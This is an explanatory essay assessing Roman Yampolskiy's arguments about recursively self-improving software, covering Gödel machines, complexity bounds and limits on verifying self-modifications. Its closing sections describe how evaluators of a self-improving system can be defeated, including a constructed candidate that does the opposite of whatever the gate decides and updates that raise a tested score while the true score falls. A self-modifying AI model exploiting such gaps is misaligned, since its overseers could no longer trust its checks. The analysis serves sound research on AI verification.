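# Roman Yampolskiy on the limits of recursively self-improving software

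## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and which designs have been proposed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system improves itself and also becomes better at making further improvements. In 1966 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument that such a process could run away. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and those could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument starts from a machine already above the human level, and it does not cover how a program would improve itself or how anyone could tell that it had.

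*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, which the University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy posted in February 2015, defines recursively self-improving software, sorts the proposed designs and collects reasons for thinking that such software is impossible or bounded. He then presented the material as two papers at AGI-15, the 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* covers the definitions and designs, and *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* covers the objections. In a footnote to each paper, he identifies the source of the text as his book *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach*, which CRC Press published the same year. Much of the wording is identical across the versions, but a few of the differences matter.

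### Three levels, and two cases at the boundary

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels. The lowest is self-modification, in which a program rewrites its own code without getting better at its task. Some computer viruses do this. Each copy uses different-looking instructions to carry out the same algorithm, so antivirus software that looks for a known pattern misses it.

At the second level, self-improvement, performance rises but the method stays the same. For example, a genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by scoring each one against a fixed measure of fitness and breeding the next batch from the high scorers, without changing how it scores or breeds them. Gains come quickly at first, then become rarer and smaller once the search has found the easy ones.

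The third level is recursive self-improvement, in which a system can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one. It can do this many times, and each successor it produces is better than the last at producing the next. The program that starts the process is called the seed AI. Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind in 2015, so an example has to be hypothetical. A learning program might devise a better learning algorithm, adopt it, and use it to devise a third that the first would never have reached. In the conference version, Yampolskiy adds that the levels nest, since recursive improvement is a kind of improvement and improvement is a kind of modification, but he still treats them as separate classes.

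Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) contains a weaker condition, that the system "gets better at getting better", and a stronger one, that it escapes diminishing returns, so that its improvements grow more substantial with time. A system can meet the first and fail the second. For example, if each generation is 10% more skilled at design than the last, but the next improvement is always 20% harder to find, the system keeps getting better at improving itself while each gain is about 8% smaller than the one before. Yampolskiy drops the stronger condition a few pages later, where he counts a system capable of a single fundamental improvement as the most trivial case of RSI. The weaker condition is the better one to use, because under the stronger one a process that slowed down would no longer count as RSI, which would settle by definition whether RSI runs into limits.

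Yampolskiy uses computer memory to illustrate the boundary. Almost any program runs better with more memory, but he doesn't count buying more of the same type as recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory. However, extra memory might also make a system better at improving itself, by letting it run larger experiments and find improvements it would otherwise have missed. The distinction therefore works best when resources are fixed, and the test is whether a successor finds better improvements than its predecessor did with the same hardware and time.

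The second case is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. An optimising compiler is designed to produce code that runs fast, and it can be applied to its own source code. In illustrative figures that Yampolskiy borrows from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, the first application might bring a 20% gain, the second 3%, and later ones nothing after a few more rounds. If the percentages are gains in speed, the whole series makes the compiler 1.20 × 1.03, or about 1.24, times as fast.

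Real compilers usually stop improving sooner. The standard way to build GCC, a widely used compiler, is to compile it three times. An older compiler produces the first version, which contains the new optimisations but itself runs slowly. The first version then compiles the same source into a fast second version, and the second compiles it into a third. OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC* explains that the second and third must be identical, because the compilers that produced them follow the same source code. GCC's installation guide describes a difference between them as a sign of a potentially serious bug. Heylighen's second, smaller gain is possible only where the program works on its own optimised output, which differs slightly from the original and may still have room for improvement.

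A compiler can gain more speed from a record of how it runs in practice. LLVM, another compiler project, relays users' reports that rebuilding the compiler with such a record cuts compile time by 20%. But an optimiser has to preserve the behaviour of whatever it optimises, so a compiler that optimises itself produces one that makes the same transformations faster and finds no new ones. It would count as RSI if it invented a new optimisation that then helped it invent another.

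### What improves, and whose self it is

Yampolskiy accepts two measures of improvement for programs with a single job. Efficiency means solving the same problems with less time or memory, and accuracy means making fewer errors or getting closer to the best answer. He ranks efficiency gains by whether they change the program's complexity class, meaning how fast the work grows as problems get larger. He called gains within a class "linear" in February and "trivial" at the conference. Both words understate these gains, as he partly concedes, because complexity notation hides constant factors, which can decide which of two programs finishes first.

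A general system has no single measure of improvement. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Suppose a system wins 80% of its chess games and 50% of its poker games, and its successor wins 70% and 65%. If the two games count equally, the successor is better. If chess counts three times as much, it is worse. Nothing in either program determines the weights. Yampolskiy proposes aiming for higher intelligence and approximating it with IQ tests adapted to machines, but then the choice of test questions sets the weights. Any self-improving system therefore needs an evaluator, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a human judge, to decide whether a proposed change is an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes the evaluator part of the definition, so "better" always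 means better according to some evaluator.

The word "self" is also a problem, because if a system replaces most of its code from one generation to the next, the code cannot be what makes it the same system. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding this by reading "RSI" as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This only partly resolves the difficulty, because the systems are now linked by their goals instead of their code, and someone has to be able to tell whether the goals are still the same.

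"Source code" also only partly fits current AI. A neural network's abilities lie mostly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and you can tell little about what it can do from the code that runs it. Chen and colleagues separate the weights from what they call the harness: the prompts, tools, stored memory and connecting program that turn a model into an agent. Both people and the agent can read and edit the harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several recent systems that edit their scaffold (another word for the harness) or their codebase, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The latter went from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems.

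Yampolskiy's phrase describes such systems well. It also covers a system that rewrites its own training program and then uses it to train a successor, since editing the code indirectly changes the weights. It doesn't cover a model that trains on data it has generated, because this changes the weights but not the code. The omission matters in practice because an engineer or an agent can usually predict the effect of changing a line of code, but hardly ever the effect of changing a weight.

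### Who makes the changes, and how they find them

In November 2026 the question of the "self" came up again, this time about AI companies. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that where we draw a system's boundary affects what we think it can do. The engineers who choose a language model's tasks are outside help if the boundary includes only the model, but they are part of what is improving if it includes the whole company.

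Yampolskiy distinguishes direct RSI, in which the system makes all its own modifications, from indirect RSI, in which it shares that work with people or other AI systems. He saw a limited version of indirect RSI in how computer scientists worked in 2015, using steadily better software tools to build better AI. He was reluctant to call this self-improvement, since the scientists themselves did not change. The division of labour has shifted a good deal since then, though the process is still indirect. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's account that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged, while the choice of research problems remained a bottleneck.

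The distinction concerns who makes the changes, not who approves them. A program could write every line of its successor and still need a person to approve each line. Chen and colleagues classify systems by who approves the changes, and they place nearly all the work they surveyed in a middle category, where an automatic signal scores the changes and people audit the outcome.

Yampolskiy also divides designs by how they find improvements. In one kind, a system assumed to have some scientific competence engineers its own replacement and tests it. The coding agents mentioned above are of this kind. He calls whether any system can deliberately invent something more capable than itself the fundamental open problem of the field.

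The other kind uses brute-force search to consider every possible string of source code up to some length and select one that provably does better. With unlimited time, the search will find one if it exists. But even a thousand bits, about 125 characters of text, can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, different strings. Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, instead gives each program a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. It works in rounds, each with twice the total time of the one before, so short programs get long trials early on and every program eventually gets a turn. If a program with a share of one in a million solves the problem, the search takes roughly a million times as long as that program would have taken alone.

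### The Gödel machine

The most fully developed design in Yampolskiy's survey is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two programs on one computer. The first interacts with the outside world and can be any learning method, good or bad. The second searches for proofs, starting from axioms that the designers supply. Some axioms describe what each hardware instruction does, so that the searcher can derive the contents of memory at one moment from the contents the moment before. Others state what is known about the environment, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, and the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability. The axioms also describe the initial software, including the proof searcher itself.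 Schmidhuber notes that this is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. A utility function defines "better" numerically, typically as the total reward expected between now and the end of the machine's life.

A later version, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), allows the hardware to be a neural network and the initial program to be a pattern of activity in it, so the theory does not depend on source code in the everyday sense.

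The proof searcher runs what Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, and divides time among them using Levin's method. A proof technique can read any part of the machine's memory, but it can extend a proof only through a handful of instructions, none of which can add an incorrect step, so checking the result is trivial. The proof technique also writes a candidate for the machine's new software. The Gödel machine therefore searches through methods of proof and produces new code together with an argument for adopting it, so Yampolskiy is wrong to list it as a variant of search through all possible source code. The difference matters because a machine meant to maximize its reward over its whole life cannot try out candidates one by one, since a full trial of the first would use up that life. A proof can establish in far less time what a trial would have shown.

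The machine adopts a candidate when it has proved a statement of this form:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

Here u is expected utility, and t₁ is a time set far enough ahead to allow the final checks. At t₁, control passes to the candidate, which may overwrite all the existing software, including the proof searcher. The proof can establish the inequality without calculating either side. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, for instance, it may be enough to show that the installation takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

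Under Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, any rewrite the machine adopts in this way is globally optimal. The machine can take the first provable improvement without getting stuck with a mediocre one, because a machine that does not switch keeps searching. The utility of not switching, on the right-hand side of the inequality, therefore already includes any better rewrites the search would find later. If waiting were the better choice, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

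"Globally optimal" is a narrower claim than it sounds, because the theorem compares switching now only with waiting for what this particular searcher would find, not with every program that could exist. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof, and the machine skips any improvement whose value it cannot prove. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the guarantee to a scheme for language models, but again only for changes that come with a certified proof.

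The theorem also has two stated assumptions, that the utility function can be formalised and that the axioms are consistent. For the guarantee to hold in the world, the axioms must also be true, because consistent axioms that misdescribe the hardware or the environment can still yield a valid proof in favour of a harmful rewrite. Even with true axioms, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, restricts what such a system can prove about its own reliability.

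The design is impractical because the search can take too long. Schmidhuber shows that if some proof technique would find a proof in a certain number of steps, his searcher needs at most that number multiplied by a constant, which is one divided by the technique's share of the running time. Complexity theorists ignore this constant because it stays the same however hard the problem becomes, but it can be too large for any real computer. For example, a technique of 50 instructions, each chosen from 10 possibilities, gets one part in 10⁵⁰ of the running time. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 10³² seconds to reach that technique's first step, which is hundreds of trillions of times the age of the universe.

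Schmidhuber says the corresponding constants for earlier methods of universal search are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He presents the Gödel machine's ability to rewrite its own proof searcher, and so shrink the constant, as its advantage. The machine can do this in principle, but its original searcher has to find the first proof that justifies a rewrite, and the full constant applies to that search. He ends the paper with the practical question this raises, namely which useful theorems the designers should add to the axioms so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

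### Systems that ran

Schmidhuber had built less ambitious self-improving programs earlier. Yampolskiy describes them in the conference version of his survey, though not in the February version, and credits Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for RSI. In his 1987 diploma thesis, Schmidhuber applied genetic programming, a method of evolving programs, to itself in order to find better ways of evolving them. He later designed neural networks that could inspect and change the rule for updating their own weights. In 2001, a network built by his former student Sepp Hochreiter learned an excellent learning algorithm, though only for quadratic functions.

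Another of these systems, the Success-Story Algorithm, let a program modify itself freely, including the way it made modifications. The algorithm periodically reviewed the program's history and undid changes that had not led it to earn reward faster. Schmidhuber reports that learners of this type solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe.

The same conference paper states that no working RSI software was known to exist. The two statements are consistent only if "RSI" means something different in each. Schmidhuber's programs had the recursive structure, since what they improved included their own means of improvement. But none of them replaced itself with something fundamentally more capable several times in a row, as Yampolskiy's third level requires.

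The Success-Story Algorithm judged changes by their results, and Schmidhuber regarded the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory because it relied on proof. Later work has partly returned to judging changes by results. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) address the difficulty of proving anything about learning systems that can be judged only through noisy measurements. Their system accepts a modification on statistical evidence of improvement and limits the total risk of error over the whole sequence of changes. Some accepted changes may still be mistakes, and a stricter standard of evidence also rejects more real improvements.

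## Arguments that a system cannot build something more intelligent than itself

Yampolskiy groups together his objections to the possibility of recursively self-improving software, but they support two separate claims, that intelligence has an upper limit and that no system can raise its own intelligence. Neither claim implies the other. A system far below the limit could still improve itself, and if no system could improve itself, the process would fail at the first step even without a limit.

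### Ceilings on intelligence

The least disputed limit is physical. Every program runs on hardware, and physics limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations a second. Today's largest data centres weigh thousands of tonnes and have roughly a million AI chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁶ low-precision calculations a second, a data centre with a million of them would perform 10²² a second. Even if each calculation takes a thousand logical operations, Lloyd's limit for one kilogram is about 5 × 10²⁵ times higher.

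Lloyd's computer is unlikely to be built, since it would run at about a billion degrees. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives stricter limits, including 10³⁹ operations a second for a more realistic machine that stores its data in atomic nuclei. Even that limit would leave a great deal of room for improvement.

These figures are limits on speed and memory. Yampolskiy extends them to intelligence by arguing that more complex systems need more parts and therefore more matter, so a finite supply of matter means finite intelligence. This argument doesn't establish how high the limit is, because nobody knows how much intelligence a kilogram of well-arranged matter can support.

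Other limits come from the problems themselves. Researchers have solved checkers, which ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no amount of intelligence will beat a perfect player. But that limit applies only to checkers, and as Yampolskiy says, pure mathematics supplies problems of unlimited difficulty. Some of those are undecidable. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. A more capable system can still settle more cases than a less capable one. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay opposing such objections, accepts that a self-improving mind with no sensory input would have a mathematical limit, but puts it at the level of a civilisation vastly larger than the visible universe.

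Yampolskiy also appeals to complexity classes. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a time that grows only as a power of their size, and NP contains those whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. If P and NP differ, he argues, some problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. The last step is wrong, because a better algorithm can also improve results on the same hardware. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The crudest program checks every possible route, and with 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. A method from the 1960s, which stores the best partial routes and reuses them, finds the exact answer in about 4 × 10⁸ steps. Both methods take exponentially longer as cities are added, as one would expect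 from the theory, but with 20 cities the better one does a hundred million times less work.

In *A computability argument against superintelligence*, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann (2012) argues from undecidability instead. He arranges cognitive systems in an infinite hierarchy and argues that human-level intelligence lies no higher than a level called Σ₂. Questions at this level ask whether there is some x for which a checkable condition holds for every y. One example is whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs, which is true if there is some number such that the program never halts on any larger input, however long it runs. No algorithm can answer every such question. Some problems at this level grow in complexity faster than any computable function, so Wiedermann concludes that even exponential growth in computing power would not lead to superintelligence.

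That conclusion depends on defining superintelligence as a higher level of the hierarchy. According to Yampolskiy, Wiedermann accepts that future machines will solve the problems people can solve, but much faster and more reliably. Under this definition, a machine that did a century's worth of mathematics in an afternoon would still count as human-level. If it were equally far ahead of people in everything else, it would also be an ultraintelligent machine by Good's definition.

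Yampolskiy replies to all these arguments that current systems are probably very far below the limits, so a process that eventually stopped at one of them could still produce something that seemed superintelligent to people today. The limits rule out infinite improvement but are no reason to expect improvement to stop soon.

In his conclusion, Yampolskiy claims that the problem of creating RSI software is "likely" NP-complete, which would put it among the hardest problems in NP. He bases this on *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, in which Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied how a system should allocate its own thinking. They proved, for instance, that it is NP-complete to divide time among programs whose answers improve the longer they run.

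But NP-completeness is a property of a precisely defined family of yes-or-no questions. Proving it requires showing that every "yes" has a justification that a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem in NP translates into this one. Creating RSI software is a single engineering task, and nobody has said what its instances are, how to measure their size, or how to check quickly that a program will go on improving itself. Rice's theorem rules out a check that works for all programs. A task also doesn't become NP-complete just because NP-complete problems come up along the way. Conitzer and Sandholm found that another of their problems is PSPACE-hard, which most complexity theorists think puts it outside NP. If difficulty carried over as Yampolskiy suggests, creating RSI software would probably be too hard to count as NP-complete.

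### Can a program output a more complex program?

The claim that no system can raise its own intelligence is often stated in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. In June 2008 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney asked the members of SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity, whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, listed several arguments against the idea. One was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Another was that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". Yampolskiy's paper repeats both arguments in nearly the same words.

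The claim about Turing machines is false, as Peter de Blanc showed on the list a week later. Imagine a machine that contains a model number and outputs a copy of itself with that number increased by one. The machine has infinitely many descendants, all different. Let K be the complexity of machine 1. Only finitely many machines have complexity K or less, because there are only finitely many programs that short. So some descendant has complexity greater than K. Call the earliest one machine N. Machine N − 1 has complexity K or less, so it outputs a machine more complex than itself.

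McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted this and stated the correct theorem. The complexity of a program's output is at most the sum of the program's complexity, its input's complexity and a small constant. A machine can therefore output a machine more complex than itself, but with no input the increase at each step is small. McCabe thought the theorem mattered little for artificial intelligence. A billion PCs can do far more together than one can, but they have roughly the same algorithmic complexity as one because "make a billion of these" is a short instruction.

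### Mahoney's bound

That September Mahoney announced a draft paper with a formal definition of RSI, which Yampolskiy summarises. A goal is a function that gives every output a numerical score. A program is scored on its output after a given number of steps, and the output counts as 0 if the program has not finished. A program has the goal if more time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it. Roughly, program Q improves on program P if both have the same goal and Q gets a higher score in the same time, without falling behind P later.

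An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of which improves on the one before. To make the series self-generating, Mahoney uses the input −1 as a request for a successor. P₁ is an RSI program if every program in the series answers that request with the next one:

Pₙ(−1) = Pₙ₊₁

Very simple programs can satisfy this definition. Suppose G scores a number by its size. Let P₁ output t, P₂ output 2t, and P₃ output 3t, and let each program, when given −1 as input, print a copy of itself with the multiplier raised by one. Once t is large enough for the programs to finish, each scores higher than its predecessor, though none is any more intelligent. Mahoney called the RSI program he wrote to go with the draft "rather trivial".

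His bound follows from the way the series is generated. To reconstruct Pₙ, you need only P₁, the number n, and a short instruction to request a successor n − 1 times. If K stands for algorithmic complexity, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

where c is the length of that instruction and does not depend on n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, so the complexity of the series grows at most logarithmically. For the millionth version, log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. A million rounds of self-improvement therefore add only about 20 bits, apart from the constant. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that an RSI system would gain very little knowledge in practice.

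The derivation assumes a deterministic system that receives no outside input. If the hundredth version reads a gigabyte of new data, P₁ and n no longer determine the next version, which can contain up to eight billion additional bits. Random numbers have the same effect. Mahoney deliberately excluded outside information. In a message that Denis (2008) quotes in *Re: A model of RSI*, he wrote that RSI "does not make use of external information not available at the start", and he gave machine learning and human education as examples of what he would not count. Yampolskiy's definition has no such restriction, so the bound does not apply to everything he calls RSI. He leaves open whether RSI can take place in isolation.

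The bound holds within a closed system, but algorithmic complexity is a poor measure of ability because it ignores how long a program takes to run. One example is a Go program that learns only by playing against itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did. If its random choices come from a fixed seed, then the rules of Go, the learning program, the seed and the number of games completely determine the trained player. Specifying ten million as the number of games takes about 23 bits. By Mahoney's measure, training therefore adds almost nothing, yet it turns a program that plays at random into one that can beat any human.

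Complexity can also rise without any gain in ability. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that adding random digits to a program makes it more complex but no better. The same essay describes a simulated evolution in which 10⁴⁴ organisms compete. The winner is no more complex than the program that specifies the tournament, because running that program is one way to produce the winner. But the program produces the winner only after the whole tournament has run.

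*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a later work, tries to measure what a long computation adds by defining information relative to an observer with limited computing time. Under this definition, a deterministic program can create a lot of information. For example, a cryptographic generator expands a short seed into a long string that such an observer cannot tell from random digits. This information is useless in itself, but the example shows that limits on total information don't apply to what a bounded system can find out.

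Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, prove a broader result related to Mahoney's. No system with a fixed description, fixed rules of change and a fixed starting point can generate a history containing irreducibly new algorithmic information, and neither can any finite number of such systems connected together. They regard physical systems as fixed in this sense, so the limit would also apply to people and human societies. Since these have plainly become more capable, the theorem cannot rule out increasing intelligence in the ordinary sense.

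### The proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy also offers what he calls a formal proof that intentional RSI is impossible. It has four steps:

1. Let R₁ be a program that is not capable of solving some problem X.
2. Suppose R₁ modifies its own source code and can then solve X.
3. The modification could count as part of the process of solving X, so R₁ was capable of solving X all along.
4. This contradicts step 1, so R₁ cannot make any such modification.

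The proof uses "not capable of solving" ambiguously. It can mean that R₁, running its present code with the time and memory available, does not solve X. Steps 1 and 2 are then compatible, because the old code fails and the new code succeeds, so step 3 does not follow. It can also mean that nothing R₁ ever does will lead to a solution, even rewriting itself and running the result. The proof is then valid, but step 1 already assumes what the proof was supposed to establish, that R₁ will never turn itself into a program that solves X.

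Suppose a program may use a billion steps on each job, and one job is to sort a million items. Its sorting method compares every item with every other, which takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, so it runs out of steps before it finishes. Between jobs, the program finds a method that sorts each half of the list separately and merges the results, and it replaces the old routine. The new method needs about 2 × 10⁷ comparisons, or 2% of the budget if each comparison takes one step. One can call the original program "capable" of sorting the list because it could become a program that can, but the difference between the two versions matters a great deal to someone who needs the list sorted within a billion steps.

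Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, gives an even smaller example, with four programs that generate one another at random. The system switches to a new program whenever it scores better. The fourth program cannot generate the best one directly, but at each step it has a 58% chance of generating the second-best, which in turn has a 75% chance of generating the best. Starting from the fourth program, the system therefore reaches the best in about three steps on average. Wang then simulated sets of up to about a million programs, and the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the size of the set. This was possible because the scores had been calculated in advance, which, as Wang points out, took longer than searching through all the programs would have. The model therefore shows that a program can lead to one it cannot produce directly,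 but it doesn't count the time needed to evaluate the programs.

Yampolskiy puts the proof informally by saying that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as its product. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not have beaten Garry Kasparov, but their machine did. *Complexity and Intelligence* dismisses the general argument with the remark "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

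### Perpetual motion, bootstraps and self-models

Three further objections rely less on formal proof. In one, Yampolskiy compares intelligence to a physical resource and suggests that a system cannot produce more of it, just as nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine. The comparison holds only if some law conserves intelligence, and he does not give one. Energy used in one place is no longer available in another, but a program can copy a better sorting method to a thousand machines without losing it. A self-improving computer also runs on electricity from outside, so the conservation of energy does not prevent it from improving.

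The analogy does have a sound core, which concerns information about the world. Let X be some fact, Y the available data about it, and Z anything that a system works out from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If somebody tosses a coin in another room, no amount of self-improvement will reveal how it landed. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept this as a ceiling, but point out that a system with limited resources never uses all the information it has, so a better method of search can make more of it usable. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, for instance, and players still improve.

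The limit is therefore serious for questions that need observation, such as whether a new drug works, and much less so for mathematics or programming. A system that works without people can still collect data. Zenil and colleagues describe an autonomous scientific agent that reads instruments and runs its own experiments.

Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" is that a system may be too complex to understand itself. He says that a squirrel, for example, cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. He adds that understanding a system may take exponentially more intelligence as the system grows more complex, so a program that fully understands itself at first could lose that ability as it improves.

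This could slow self-improvement down, but would stop it only if improving a system required understanding all of it. Programmers routinely improve software that no single person fully understands. The program in the sorting example needs information only about what its sorting routine receives and returns, not about the rest of its code. Human brains evolved without anyone understanding how they worked. Yampolskiy also gives no evidence that the difficulty grows exponentially, and a system that found its successors hard to analyse could choose simpler ones.

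The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes in his introduction, thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. His design for a self-reproducing machine includes a description of the machine. The machine follows this description to build a copy of itself, then gives the copy a duplicate of the description. Any change to the description passes to all later generations, so complexity can accumulate. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conjecture that AI has a similar threshold, which a system reaches when it can simulate its own operation well enough to choose its own modifications. They find no evidence that current language models have reached it.

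Yampolskiy's remaining objection is that such a simulation is impossible. He argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none for recording the result. Any memory it adds becomes part of the system and must also be modeled, so adding memory never solves the problem.

A system cannot hold a complete, simultaneous copy of everything in its own memory, but a program's code can be far smaller than the memory it uses when it runs. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code and do anything computable with it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, because an unlimited simulation might never finish.

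Yampolskiy is right that some computations have no shortcut, so a system may be unable to predict what it will think without thinking it. But it can choose between two versions of a routine by trying both on a small case, without predicting all of its future behaviour. With a thousand items, a slow sorting method makes about 500,000 comparisons and a fast one about 10,000, which is enough to show which is likely to be quicker on a million. The trial does not prove that the fast method sorts every list correctly.

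## Whether a system can check its own changes, and what follows for safety

Yampolskiy also doubts that a self-improving system could tell whether its successor is better. His main reason is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

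The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual programs are easy to judge. Computer scientists have proved, for instance, that merge sort sorts every list correctly. Yampolskiy therefore overstates the theorem when he writes that nobody can test an arbitrarily chosen program for such a property. A self-improving system can discard any candidate it cannot judge, as long as it finds some changes it can verify. Yampolskiy partly accepts this, since he says programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem.

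### The candidate that does the opposite

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives the modern form of the argument. Its evaluator, called a gate, examines the current program p and a candidate q, and must always halt with a decision to accept or reject q. The paper uses a very simple score, which is 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that is no better than p, and complete if it never rejects one that is better.

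No gate can accept every improvement and reject every other candidate. Let p be a program with a score of 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if it rejects q. If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a candidate that is no improvement. If it rejects q, it has rejected a real improvement. Such a q exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its own source code.

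Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. In their second theorem, which goes further, the evaluator only has to return one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any, and it can read the code of the program that generates the list. Even this is impossible, because the generator can propose a candidate that is good only if the evaluator doesn't select it.

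Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any pair, a deterministic program could try every possible sequence of tosses and accept whenever most of them lead to acceptance. That program would be the perfect gate that the first theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't eliminate it.

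Soundness alone is easy, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful gate accepts a change only when it comes with a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must reject infinitely many real improvements. But it could still accept infinitely many others, so the theorem doesn't show that progress would stop.

Both guarantees hold again if the evaluator has fixed limits. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the evaluator considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. It can then run them all and pick one that scores higher than p. The contrary candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole evaluator, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

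These guarantees cover only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the first program solves them all, but too slowly for the time limit, so its tested score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. The evaluator approved every update, and no program in the series was designed to deceive it. Occasional tests with a longer time limit, which Moser and colleagues recommend, would have revealed the loss.

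### Choosing the tests and marking the answers

Yampolskiy also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a system has four candidate rewrites, each either good or bad, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. Testing three rewrites then reveals nothing about the fourth, so no order of testing is better than another. He infers that a search through all possible minds is infeasible, because nothing narrows it down. But a change that speeds up one sorting job usually speeds up others, and a system that uses this pattern can search more efficiently. The theorems are a serious problem only for a system that starts with no information about such patterns.

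A harder problem is deciding whether a successor is better when it has improved at poker but become worse at chess. Yampolskiy claims that no change is strictly an improvement, because every gain brings a loss elsewhere. This is an exaggeration, since a system that finds a better poker program can keep its old chess program and use each for its own game, though this takes more storage. The trade-off is harder to avoid when a single neural network plays both games, because training it on poker may change the weights it uses for chess.

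Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be general only relative to a stated distribution of tasks, and that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make it lose that status. The effect depends on the kind of change. If only 1% of the tasks change, a system's average score changes by at most one percentage point, so a system well above the threshold stays above it. But replacing every task with a slightly different one can lower its score much more. Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure, including one the system runs on itself, can certify generality without error. Self-improvement requires less than this, because the system only has to compare two versions of itself on a chosen set of tasks, but the comparison can mislead if the set is badly chosen.

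Yampolskiy thinks no one has yet solved the problem of how a system could test for intelligence above its own level. For some tasks this isn't difficult, because checking an answer takes much less ability than finding it. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and a weak chess program can detect checkmate in a game between two much stronger ones. Research plans and long-term advice can't be checked this way. The evaluator has to judge the reasoning, and a weaker evaluator may miss its flaws.

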